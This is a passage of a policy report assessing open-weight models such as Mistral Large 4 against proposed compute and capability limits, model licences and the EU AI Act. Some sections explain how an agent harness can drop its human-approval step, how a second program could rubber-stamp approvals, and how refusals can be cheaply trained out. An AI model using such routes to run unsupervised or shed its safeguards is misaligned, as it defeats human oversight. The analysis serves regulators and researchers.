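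Sarvam's planned model is the most likely to fall under the proposed rules. At the estimated 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, it would exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 but stay below the 10^25 at which ControlAI would require a licence and *Keep the Future Human* would require a report. It could also count as a forbidden agent under capability-based rules if Sarvam meets its goals in coding and cybersecurity. There is some reason to doubt that it will, because its current model did so badly at command-line work in April. Sarvam has so far published the weights of its main models and has had no reason to withhold any.

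Jais 2 may already be over MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A model with 70 billion weights reaches that limit after about 2.4 trillion training tokens, which is not many for its size. Falcon-H1 34B, from which TII developed its largest Arabic model, went well past the limit in 2025. Neither model is close to the frontier, so these cases reflect MIRI's low threshold more than any danger from Arabic models. Further growth in the Gulf or India would depend on chip supply, which an American rule of November 2026 affects in five of these countries.

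The adapted models are harder to classify because the result depends on whether the rules count the compute used to train the base model. LatamGPT's own run took about an eighth of MIRI's limit. Adding the base model's training, as *Keep the Future Human* proposes, raises its total to about 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A regulator who counted this way would treat LatamGPT, a cultural project with a budget of half a million dollars, as a larger training effort than Sarvam's. The same method would add the compute of two Qwen models to SEA-LION v4.5's total.

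None of the teams that adapt foreign models seems able to produce a forbidden model by itself, but they could help one spread. If a developer in a third country published such a model after American and Chinese companies had stopped, it would be the best base available to these teams. AI Singapore and Typhoon's developers have already changed bases several times. The teams would have strong reason to train the new model further in Thai, Malay and Vietnamese, and to publish the result.

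## Measuring how close these models come to what the rules would forbid

A foreign release defeats a tool-only regime only if the model exceeds the limit set by the rules. An assessor can estimate the model's training compute, compare its test scores with those of the best closed models, or test how much it can do without human help. These methods can give different results for the same model. Mistral Large 4 is a good test case because it is close to several of the proposed limits.

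### Training compute

Mistral has not published how many tokens it used for Large 4, so outsiders can only estimate the compute. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, a model with 49 billion active parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) explains that the alternative count of 52 billion includes the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. With that count, the model would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 32 trillion tokens.

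The other method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed the run achieves (its utilisation) and the training time. Nvidia advertises about 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second for this generation of Grace Blackwell chip at 16-bit precision, but this assumes a shortcut for skipping zeros that training runs rarely use. Without it, the top speed is half that, 2.5 × 10^15. At 40% utilisation, 3,800 chips complete 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per second and reach 10^25 FLOP in about 30 days.

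The power supply suggests that "3,800" counts single chips, though Nvidia also sells them in pairs, and 3,800 pairs would be 7,600 chips. Mistral's 10-megawatt cluster has about 2.6 kilowatts for each of 3,800 chips, which is enough for the chip, its share of the other equipment and the cooling. With 7,600 chips there would be 1.3 kilowatts each, barely more than the chip alone can draw.

The length of the run matters more. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that training took roughly two months, twice as long as the run would need to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

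| Method | Assumptions | Estimated training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 19.6 trillion (400 per active parameter) | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Tokens | 34 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Tokens | 47 trillion (the same ratio as K2 Horizon's flagship) | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 60 days at 20% utilisation | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| Hardware | 60 days at 40% utilisation | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| Hardware | 60 days at 40%, all in 8-bit arithmetic | 3.9 × 10^25 |

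The ratio of 400 tokens per active parameter comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which found in August 2025 that recent models used about twenty times as much data per parameter as DeepMind's rule recommends. Comparing the two methods suggests that the 8-bit estimate is too high, because it would require about 134 trillion tokens, nearly four times the 36 trillion reported for Alibaba's Qwen. The most likely range is 6 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25.

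The three further weeks of reinforcement learning would have added 7 × 10^24 to the total if the whole cluster had worked on it at 40% utilisation. The real figure is probably much lower, because reinforcement learning spends a lot of its time generating text, which leaves much of the chips' arithmetic capacity unused.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the proposal:

- The cluster would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 after three days at 40% utilisation, so Large 4 breaches it under every assumption in the table.
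- Large 4 could be on either side of 10^25, where ControlAI's licence and the reporting duty in *Keep the Future Human* begin, and so could a developer's honest estimate made before training. ControlAI would also license the data centre itself, whose top speed is about 95 times the proposed threshold.
- The same cluster would need more than eight years to reach the outright limit of 10^27 in *Keep the Future Human*.

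Among the other models, K2 Horizon's flagship and Apertus 70B exceed MIRI's limit but stay below 10^25, if their developers' token counts are right. Sarvam's current 105-billion-weight model is below both.

Apertus also shows that a compute test can miss differences in capability. Its training took about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, within the range for Large 4, yet it scored close to GPT-3.5 on exam questions. A regulator using compute alone would put Apertus and Large 4 in nearly the same class. The test is also hard to apply when a developer gives no details about training. In those cases Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark performance. That is reasonable for research, but a regulator who used such an estimate would in effect be applying a capability test. Even when some details are public, the estimate can be too imprecise to show whether a model exceeds a threshold. Epoch's list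 of models above 10^25 FLOP includes Metabrain, from the Saudi oil company Aramco, at a low-precision estimate of 1.1 × 10^25. If the true figure were 10% lower, Metabrain would not be on the list.

### Capability relative to the frontier

A compute limit is meant to stand in for a model's capabilities, which benchmarks measure. FrontierCode 2.0, a private test from the coding company Cognition, measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes to it. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a later version of the command-line test that IFM ran on K2 Horizon. The table compares Large 4's scores, released on 29 October 2026 or shortly afterwards, with those of the best open and closed models that have comparable figures.

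| Test | Large 4 | Best open rival listed | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% | Claude Fable 5.2, 49.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 41% | GLM-5.3, 40% | Claude Mythos 5.1, 60.9% |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57% | Not given |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 5 | 26 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |

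The open-model scores on the first three tests come from Mistral's own charts. Anthropic published the Fable 5.2 figure on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Nolan reported the Mythos 5.1 figure. The companies may have used different agent software and let their models reason for different lengths of time, so a gap of a few points would mean little. The gaps here are much larger, with Fable 5.2 producing acceptable work about two and a half times as often as Large 4.

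Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. Mistral's own figures show it leading by 0.4 points on one test and one point on another, and the company describes it as "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3 on a broader coding index. Large 4 scored 48% on that index, although Mistral had reported 49.8% for the weaker preview, so the test conditions probably changed. The comparison also leaves out Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released six days after Large 4's. Mistral's claim has better support from blind comparisons by the data company Surge. Human graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's in 64% of cases, to Kimi K3's in 64%, and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's in 56%. They preferred Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's in 78%.

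The claim about cybersecurity is weaker. Pierre Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber", but Mistral's own chart shows DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro ahead of it. Maier points out that Large 4 won one part of that index partly because several closed rivals refused the task. An assessor who ignored those refusals would conclude that Large 4 is far more capable than Opus 5.5.

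Large 4 places lower in independent rankings of general ability. Its preview scored 38 on the Intelligence Index in early October, behind open models from four Chinese developers (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). Maier lists the released model at 26 points on the latest version of the index, tenth of 23 models.

The tests changed, so the drop from 38 to 26 doesn't mean that the model got worse. The same problem affects comparisons with models from Abu Dhabi and Korea. K2 Horizon's flagship and Motif 3 each scored 47 in August or September, yet Downing reports that Large 4's preview ranked first outside the United States and China with 38. Those scores and that ranking can both be right only if the index became harder in between. An assessor should compare all three models on the same version of the index before concluding that Mistral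 leads this group.

Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or upgraded several tests on 27 October, and 60% of its index now uses private questions or withheld answers. The gap between the best open and closed models widened from 3 points to 12. One explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests, or that the answers leak into training data. Another is that the new tests involve longer and harder work, which closed models do better anyway. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports the first explanation. It found open models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

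A capability test can also miss abilities it wasn't designed to measure. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as mainly text-based and in English, so Large 4's training on more than 160 languages adds little to its score. And because a model can't be tested until it exists, a regulator who wants to prevent a training run has to rely on compute instead.

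### Is Large 4 a tool or an agent?

Mistral says Large 4 "runs general-purpose agents that gather information, use tools, and produce finished deliverables". As with other language models, separate software carries out the actions. To fix a bug, for example, a programmer could connect the model to a small program that works like this:

1. The program sends the model the bug report and a list of actions it may request, such as searching the code, editing a file or running the tests.
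2. The model replies with a request, perhaps to search for the function named in the report.
3. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's text.
4. The model asks for the next action, and the two continue until the tests pass, the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out.

If the program asks a person to approve each action, most people would call the result a tool. The programmer can remove that approval step with a small change to the code. The programmer can also give the model passwords for other systems, permission to start more copies of itself, and a file for keeping notes between sessions. After these changes, the model can work for hours towards a broad goal with nobody watching.

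Aguirre's definition of autonomy covers systems that someone can easily modify in this way, so Large 4 meets it. It also meets his test for generality because it handles law, finance and satellite images as well as code. His test for intelligence, which compares a system with human experts at its best tasks, is the hardest to apply. Large 4 is best at security tasks, and Mistral reports that the preview solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions. But unlike much expert work, these exercises have a known solution and a clear end, and four out of five of the model's changes on FrontierCode did not meet maintainers' standards. A strict regulator could reasonably put Large 4 in the class that needs approval before training, though a lenient one could leave it out.

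Mistral Large 4 would probably be legal under the American bill to ban superintelligence, because it doesn't match people across a broad range of tasks. ControlAI's proposed ban on AI that improves other AI is more of a problem for Mistral, because Large 4 can write and test software, including the software that trains models.

For a rule about publishing weights, Large 4 should count as an agent, even if nearly everyone uses it as a tool, such as a supervised coding assistant. Regulating how the model is used would work only on Mistral's own servers, because once the weights are public, each user chooses the surrounding software.

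One measure of a model's ability as an agent is its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. According to The Decoder, a Lyptus Research study based on 291 cybersecurity tasks found that the best models' horizon doubled every 5.7 months from 2024. Open models trailed by about 5.7 months, or one doubling, so they could handle tasks roughly half as long. Mistral seems not to have published a time horizon for Large 4.

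Such results depend heavily on how much the tester spends. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. Some users of a published model will also have more money or better software than the original testers had, so an assessor shouldn't treat a low score as the model's limit. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3, a current open model that Large 4 roughly equals in coding, to turn published Firefox security fixes, which users had not yet received, into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

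The autonomy test is also an imperfect measure of danger. A delivery robot might work all day without help and be harmless, while a model that does poorly alone could still give a skilled criminal valuable advice.

### How many months behind

An open model's lag is the time between its release and that of the first closed model to reach its score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag using a scale on which Artificial Analysis places models released years apart. The firm uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is.

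Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, on 4 November 2026. It matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Raschka compared only public models and notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

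Other measurements mostly give longer lags, especially in cybersecurity:

- Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities on 16 October 2026.
- The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also studied cyber capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with closed models released four to seven months earlier, and further behind on long autonomous tasks than on narrow ones. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.
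- For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

Neither Raschka nor Epoch AI gives a lag for Mistral, but it can be roughly estimated from their results. Large 4 scored about 20 points below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index, so in general ability it is almost certainly more than three months behind. In coding it is level with GLM-5.3, which trails by six to seven months in the related field of cybersecurity. A reasonable guess for Large 4 overall is six months to a year, closer to six months in coding and closer to a year on broad tests with private questions.

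### From a lag to a date

Suppose a regime forbade any model that could score 49% on FrontierCode 2.0. Fable 5.2 reached that level on 9 November 2026. Adding a lag to that date gives an estimate of when anyone could download a model as good:

| Lag applied | Source of the lag | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 12 January 2027 |
| 175 days | Amazon Ergo at release | 3 May 2027 |
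| 6 to 12 months | The guess for Mistral above | May to November 2027 |

The calculation uses the lag on the day the weights came out, because that is how long the public waited. The 93-day figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro instead measures how old its level of ability had become by December. All these dates are approximate, because the lag in general ability may differ from the lag on a single coding test. Open models also come out at intervals, so a capability that appears just after one release may not reach open models until the next.

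If the United States and China had both joined the regime, only the last row would still apply, and its figure is based on a moving frontier that Mistral can learn from. After a halt, Mistral would have no new American or Chinese models to copy from or compete with, which would probably slow it down, but the forbidden level would stay fixed while Mistral bought more chips. MIRI's estimate for the next closest developer, a couple of years, allows for slower progress than the table does. A careful estimate would range from about one year to two or more.

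If the rules forbid something that no public model can do yet, the assessor has no date from which to count the lag. They must first forecast when a leading company will reach that level, then add the lag, and the errors in the two steps add up. Private models make the forecast harder, because a company may already have reached that level without announcing it.

Many people who downloaded such a model could not run it, since even the compressed Large 4 needs four data-centre chips. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier models within a year. If that still holds, people could run a model at Fable 5.2's level at home by about November 2027, provided someone is still training and publishing small models of that quality.

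## Checking whether a licence restrains anyone

In practice, licences stop companies from doing certain kinds of business with a model. They do little to stop someone who already has a forbidden model's weights from using them, though in principle they might.

### Six questions to ask in order

An assessor can read any model licence by asking:

1. Who may use the model?
2. What may they use it for, and do the same limits apply to its outputs?
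3. Is there a limit on the user's size or revenue?
4. May users modify the model and pass it on, and on what terms?
5. Which country's law governs the licence, and where would a dispute go?
6. What ends the right to use the model?

A bank that wants to use Mistral Large 2 in its daily work can stop at the second question, because Mistral AI's research licence excludes anything employees do as part of their jobs, including tests and prototypes meant to lead to revenue. The third question needs care when a company belongs to a group. Under Mistral's 2025 licence, the limit of $20 million in monthly revenue applies to the whole group's worldwide revenue, and an employee is subject to the employer's total.

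### What seven licences allow

Mistral used Apache 2.0 for Large 3 but wrote its own terms for Large 2 and Large 4. TII wrote a licence for Falcon 180B, and Cohere added a use policy to a standard Creative Commons licence for Command A. In December 2024, LG released EXAONE 3.5, a family of Korean models, for research only. BLOOM's developers wrote a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) that includes its list of banned uses.

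| Licence | Permitted uses | Selling access to the model | Sharing modified versions | What ends the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Any | Yes | Yes, with notices | Suing over patents ends the patent licence only |
| Mistral's research licence | Non-commercial research | No | Yes, for research | Termination by Mistral after a breach, or suing Mistral over intellectual property |
| Large 4 | Any | Only with a separate licence | Yes, with notices | Permission depends on meeting the conditions |
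| Falcon 180B | Any, except four banned uses | Not through a shared service without permission | Yes, with the same limits | Suing over patents ends the patent licence only |
| Cohere, Command A | Non-commercial, subject to a use policy | No | Yes, non-commercially | Any breach, under the standard Creative Commons terms |
| LG, EXAONE 3.5 | Research | No | Yes, for research | Termination by LG after a breach |
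| BLOOM | Any, except 13 banned uses | Yes, with the bans passed on | Yes, with the bans passed on | No general termination clause |

Large 4's licence is a modified MIT licence with two conditions, according to 日本時事新聞's *仏ミストラル、最大AI「Mistral Large 4」の重みを公開 1兆パラメーター、商用利用も可* (2026). Users must keep the copyright and licence notices, and a company that sells "model as a service", or has an affiliate that does, needs a separate licence before using Large 4 commercially. This service means giving outsiders access to the model over the internet with real control over its inputs, settings or training data. A company can build Large 4 into a particular feature of its product without a separate licence. KIberblick points out that it's unclear whether this covers products that let users prompt the model very freely, because the licence doesn't define how much control is too much.

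These conditions don't depend on how autonomous the model is. A company needs Mistral's permission to let customers send Large 4 any prompt, even if those customers only want help with letters, but it can run a thousand unsupervised agents for its own business without permission.

TII (2023) set a similar limit for Falcon 180B. TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a cloud company may rent out machines on which a customer runs its own copy, but needs a separate licence to sell access to a shared copy. Users who pass the model on must include the hosting limit in their own terms. The clause requiring this mistakenly cites section 8, which covers trademarks, instead of section 9, which contains the hosting rules. A court would probably see what TII meant, but a user in a dispute could exploit the mistake.

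Cohere's non-commercial limit covers outputs as well as hosting. Its research arm confirmed this on Hugging Face in reply to mrfakename's *Question*. LG went further with EXAONE 3.5 by claiming ownership of the model's outputs, but dropped the claim in a later licence. Cohere has since moved to Apache 2.0 for its 218-billion-weight Command A+ (Tech Jacks Solutions, *Cohere Releases Command A+ Under Apache 2.0*). Apache 2.0 has no use policy, so the change removed Cohere's safety terms as well as its commercial ones.

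### Whether a developer could win in court

Suppose a small company in Texas gets Large 2 from a file-sharing site and builds a paid product on it, which the research licence forbids. Mistral could sue for copyright infringement or breach of contract.

A copyright claim doesn't depend on where the company got its copy, because copying a protected work without permission is unlawful. But Mistral would first have to show that copyright covers the weights. American and European copyright law protects human creative choices. Developers choose the training data and the model's design, but a computer sets the value of each weight. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a computer-generated picture, a US appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright.

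The EU has a separate right that protects investment in databases, but it may not help, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that money spent creating data, rather than collecting it, doesn't count. Indian law treats the person who causes a computer-generated work to be created as its author, which might give Sarvam a better argument. No court appears to have decided whether a language model's weights qualify for copyright.

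A contract claim avoids that problem, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it. TII requires users to log in and accept the licence on its *Falcon-180B* page before they can download the files, and Cohere does the same for Command A. The Texas company never accepted a licence this way. Mistral anticipated such cases, so its research licence applies "regardless of the source" of the copy and treats anyone who accesses or uses the model as having agreed.

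An American court might not accept that. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), an appeals court refused to hold people to the terms of free software they had downloaded, because the terms appeared only below the download button. Mistral would have a better case against someone who saw the licence. Unsloth's page for a converted copy of Large 4, *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, names the licence near the top. It also includes a command that downloads and runs the model, so a user could start without reading the terms.

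If copyright does not protect model weights, a licence may not bind people who get them from someone else. If it does, Mistral could sue anyone who breaches its licence, provided it can identify them.

Suing abroad adds cost. Mistral's research licence puts disputes under French law in the Paris courts. Other EU countries enforce French judgments with few formalities, but Mistral would have to ask an American court to recognise one before it could collect money in Texas. LG chose arbitration in Seoul, which may be easier to enforce abroad because more than 170 countries have agreed to enforce foreign arbitration awards. Apache 2.0 and the Falcon 180B licence don't specify a governing law, so a court would first have to decide which law applies.

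Normally only the developer or another rights owner can sue when a user breaches a licence. Someone harmed by an agent the user built in breach of it would need a different claim, such as negligence.

### What has happened to people who broke the terms

There appears to be no public judgment on the licence for any of these developers' weights. The nearest French precedent concerns ordinary software. In February 2024, after a case lasting over a decade, the Paris Court of Appeal ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay more than €600,000 for using a small firm's open-source program without following its licence. The small firm could win because copyright clearly covers software and Orange was easy to find and able to pay.

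Developers have had less success with leaked weights. In early 2023 Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers under a non-commercial licence, and within about two weeks anyone could download it through a file-sharing link. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating. After a Mistral model leaked in January 2024, Mensch only suggested on the download page that the poster might consider crediting Mistral.

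Bans on particular uses are even harder to enforce. Meta's terms for Llama 2 prohibited military use. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had used a Llama model to build a chatbot for military work. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it had no way to take the model back.

Researchers led by James Jewitt at Queen's University in Canada measured how often licence terms disappear as people reuse models. Their 2025 audit covered 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of cases where developers put a model into an application, they dropped restrictive terms by publishing the application under a permissive licence. The figure doesn't measure how many people then did something the original licence forbade, and many of the developers may not have read that licence.

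Developers also disclose little about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their use policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

### Why commercial limits work better than safety limits

Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* separates limits on behaviour, such as BLOOM's list of banned uses, from limits on competition, such as TII's hosting rule. The two kinds affect different users.

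Commercial limits mostly affect companies with something to lose. Suppose a hosting licence costs €1 million a year, and a cloud company that hosts without one has a 40% chance of losing €5 million in court. The expected loss is €2 million, so the licence is cheaper, even ignoring the company's reputation and its access to the next model. An anonymous user with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being caught and facing the same judgment has an expected loss of €5,000, and probably couldn't pay the €5 million anyway.

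Developers also have more reason to enforce commercial limits, because each breach costs them sales. Mistral AI raised this concern when it introduced an earlier non-commercial licence. It was pleased that others were building profitable products on its models, but complained that this sometimes did not contribute to its own success.

A safety limit has to restrain users who may already intend to break the law. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) bans illegal uses, harm to minors or other living beings, harmful falsehoods and harassment. All four bans closely follow items on BLOOM's longer list, and TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) kept them for Falcon 3. A fraudster willing to risk prison is unlikely to worry about breaching Falcon's terms.

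Neither of Large 4's two licence conditions is a safety limit, so Mistral relies on the refusals it trained into the model. 日本時事新聞 reports that Mistral saw the model decline to attack live targets during the preview, but conceded that the model could still make real attacks easier. Mistral plans to revise the safeguards over the coming months, but KIberblick notes that people who run their own copies would have to download the new version.

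A contract can restrain dangerous use when the developer knows the user and hasn't published the weights. Mistral offers Orange Cyberdefense and other companies a special version of Large 4 for security testing, after strict checks and under contractual safeguards. If a company misuses this version, Mistral can stop supplying that company and sue it.

### Whether a tool-only clause could work

None of the seven licences limits autonomy as such. BLOOM's comes closest by banning fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. A developer that wanted to go further might write: "You may not use this model, or any model derived from it, in a system that takes more than 20 actions without a person's approval."

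A user could get round this easily by having a second program click "approve", so the clause would have to require a person to understand each action. The developer would also need to know what was happening on other people's machines. It might learn about a product on public sale, but not about an agent running inside a private company.

The clause would also have to cover distilled models. It could follow BLOOM's licence, which counts models trained to imitate BLOOM as derivatives. Proving that a rival model was distilled would be much harder than writing the clause.

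If the developer caught someone breaching the licence, it might recover little money, because courts generally award damages for the loss a breach causes and an extra agent may cost the developer nothing. Under French law a licence could set a fixed sum for each breach, although a judge can reduce the sum if it is excessive. A court order to stop would be more useful, but it works only against a user the court can reach.

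Mistral would also have to want such a clause, and it may not, since it advertises Large 4 for running agents. If a government required one, the hosting condition would be the most practical place to start. Mistral already requires companies that sell access to Large 4 to sign a separate contract, which could oblige them to limit agents and close the accounts of customers who ignored the limit. This would reach only users who lack the chips to run the model themselves.

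New terms would generally apply only to new releases. Users who received Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 hold an irrevocable licence, so Mistral can't add a tool-only clause to their copies. Falcon 180B is an exception because its users must follow the latest version of TII's use policy. TII could therefore try to ban people from running autonomous agents on copies they downloaded in 2023, but it would have trouble enforcing the ban, since most users probably never check the policy page.

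TII's and Cohere's use policies also require users to obey the laws that apply to them. If the United States banned autonomous agents, an American who turned Falcon 180B into one would breach TII's licence as well as American law. A user in a country with no such ban would breach neither.

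## Working out what the EU AI Act requires of an open model

The EU AI Act puts duties on developers, unlike licences, which are meant to restrain users. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. An assessor can work out what they require of an open model in four steps, using the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

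### Step 1: Is it a general-purpose model on the EU market?

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the guidelines' rough test, a model qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or can turn a written description into images or video. Even Prelude 9B, at about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, passes. A model that only plays chess or transcribes speech does not qualify, however much compute it took to train. Black Forest Labs' image generators may well count as general-purpose under the Act, although tool-only rules should treat them as narrow.

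The rules apply only if the developer also places the model on the EU market. Under Articles 3(9) and 3(10), this means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Uploading the weights to a public download site counts, and so does offering the model through an online service. Article 2(1)(a) applies the rules to these developers wherever they are based.

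A foreign developer can avoid the duties by clearly ruling out use of its model in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider, the Act's term for whoever carries the duties. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator. For the EU's planned 400-billion-weight model, that would probably be Domyn.

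### Step 2: Is the licence free and open?

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) excuse providers of free and open-source models from some duties. To qualify, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The guidelines rule out licences that:

- allow only research or non-commercial use
- forbid redistribution
- require further permission above a certain number of users
- require a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

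Apache 2.0 meets the conditions. Five of the other six licences compared earlier fail, including those for Large 4 and Falcon 180B, which both require separate permission to sell hosted access. BLOOM's licence could pass despite its 13 banned uses, because the guidelines accept proportionate and objective safety restrictions, although the Open Source Initiative's definition does not.

The developer also can't charge for the model, directly or indirectly. It may sell optional support, but it can't offer the model free to academics while charging commercial users. Under the guidelines, collecting users' personal data counts as payment unless the data is used only for the model's security. A developer that makes people log in before downloading should therefore check what it does with their details.

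Article 2(12) separately exempts free and open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, are banned, or must tell people they are dealing with AI. An AI system here means finished software built around a model. A programmer who gives away software that turns a language model into an agent could often rely on this exemption, but it doesn't cover the model itself.

### Step 3: Is enough information public?

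To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information about how to use it. The usage information includes the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limits, and the technical means needed to build it into a product. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data or code, so a model can qualify without being fully open.

The developer of a model that passes every step so far still has two duties. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting objections from rights holders. It must also publish a summary of the model's training content using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Mistral told Stanford CRFM that it doesn't communicate about its training datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the second duty, and it is unclear whether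 the company has published a summary for Large 4.

| Article | Duty | Free and open model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53(1)(a) | Technical documentation for authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| 53(1)(b) | Documentation for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| 53(1)(c) | Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| 53(1)(d) | Public summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
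| 54 | Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Exempt | Applies |
| 52 | Notifying the Commission | Does not apply | Applies |
| 55 | Testing, reducing risks, reporting incidents, security | Does not apply | Applies |

### Step 4: Is it a systemic-risk model?

Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, and Annex XIII lists the factors it should consider, including the model's reach, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

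The developer has to count all the training that contributes to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning, and treat 8-bit operations the same as 16-bit ones. It must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data it later discards. It can leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a teacher model used for distillation.

The distilled model in the earlier example had a total of 2.01 × 10^25 FLOP under *Keep the Future Human*. The EU guidelines leave out the teacher's training compute, so under them the total would be 10^23 FLOP plus the compute the laboratory used to generate the answers, which is probably far below the threshold.

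Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches 10^25 FLOP or the developer knows that it will. Because developers allocate chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still be within the allowed error.

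A developer can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't use its safeguards as evidence, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk.

Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four duties that Article 55 places on providers of models with systemic risk: evaluating the model, including by attacking it; assessing and reducing systemic risks; reporting serious incidents; and protecting the model against cyberattack. The open-source exemptions do not cover these models. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* welcomes the exemptions but warns that they "are not blank cheques".

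### If someone modifies the model

A person who modifies a published model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

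LatamGPT's additional training took about 2% of the compute Meta used for the original model, so its developers would not become providers under this test. Modifiers who exceed the limit have to document only their own changes and data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, they must also notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties.

The test works badly for safeguards, because removing a model's refusals takes very little compute. If Large 4 took 10^25 FLOP to train, a user could use 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it, nearly as much as TII used to train Falcon 180B, and stay within the limit. The Commission could still argue that removing refusals significantly changes the systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only an indication.

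The guidelines justify the limit on the grounds that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger changes. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, so its risk assessment for an open-weight model should cover the model with its refusals removed.

### Running three models through the steps

| | Mistral Large 4 | Falcon 180B (TII) | Command A (Cohere) |
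|---|---|---|---|
| First supplied in the EU | October 2026 | September 2023 | March 2025 |
| Training FLOP | 6 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^24 | Not known |
| Free and open licence? | No, hosting limit | No, hosting limit | No, non-commercial |
| Presumed systemic risk? | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Must comply | Already | By 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2027 |
| EU representative | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

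**Mistral Large 4** is a general-purpose model, and its duties began no later than the public preview on 6 October, three weeks before the weights were released. Its licence fails the second step. KIberblick notes that the hosting condition has no minimum revenue, so it applies to even the smallest hosting company. Mistral therefore owes the full documentation, whether or not the model presents a systemic risk.

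The last step is harder to settle because estimates of Large 4's training compute fall on both sides of 10^25. The reinforcement learning done after the preview also counts towards the total. If the total passed the threshold, Mistral could reasonably argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, given how far it trails the best closed models.

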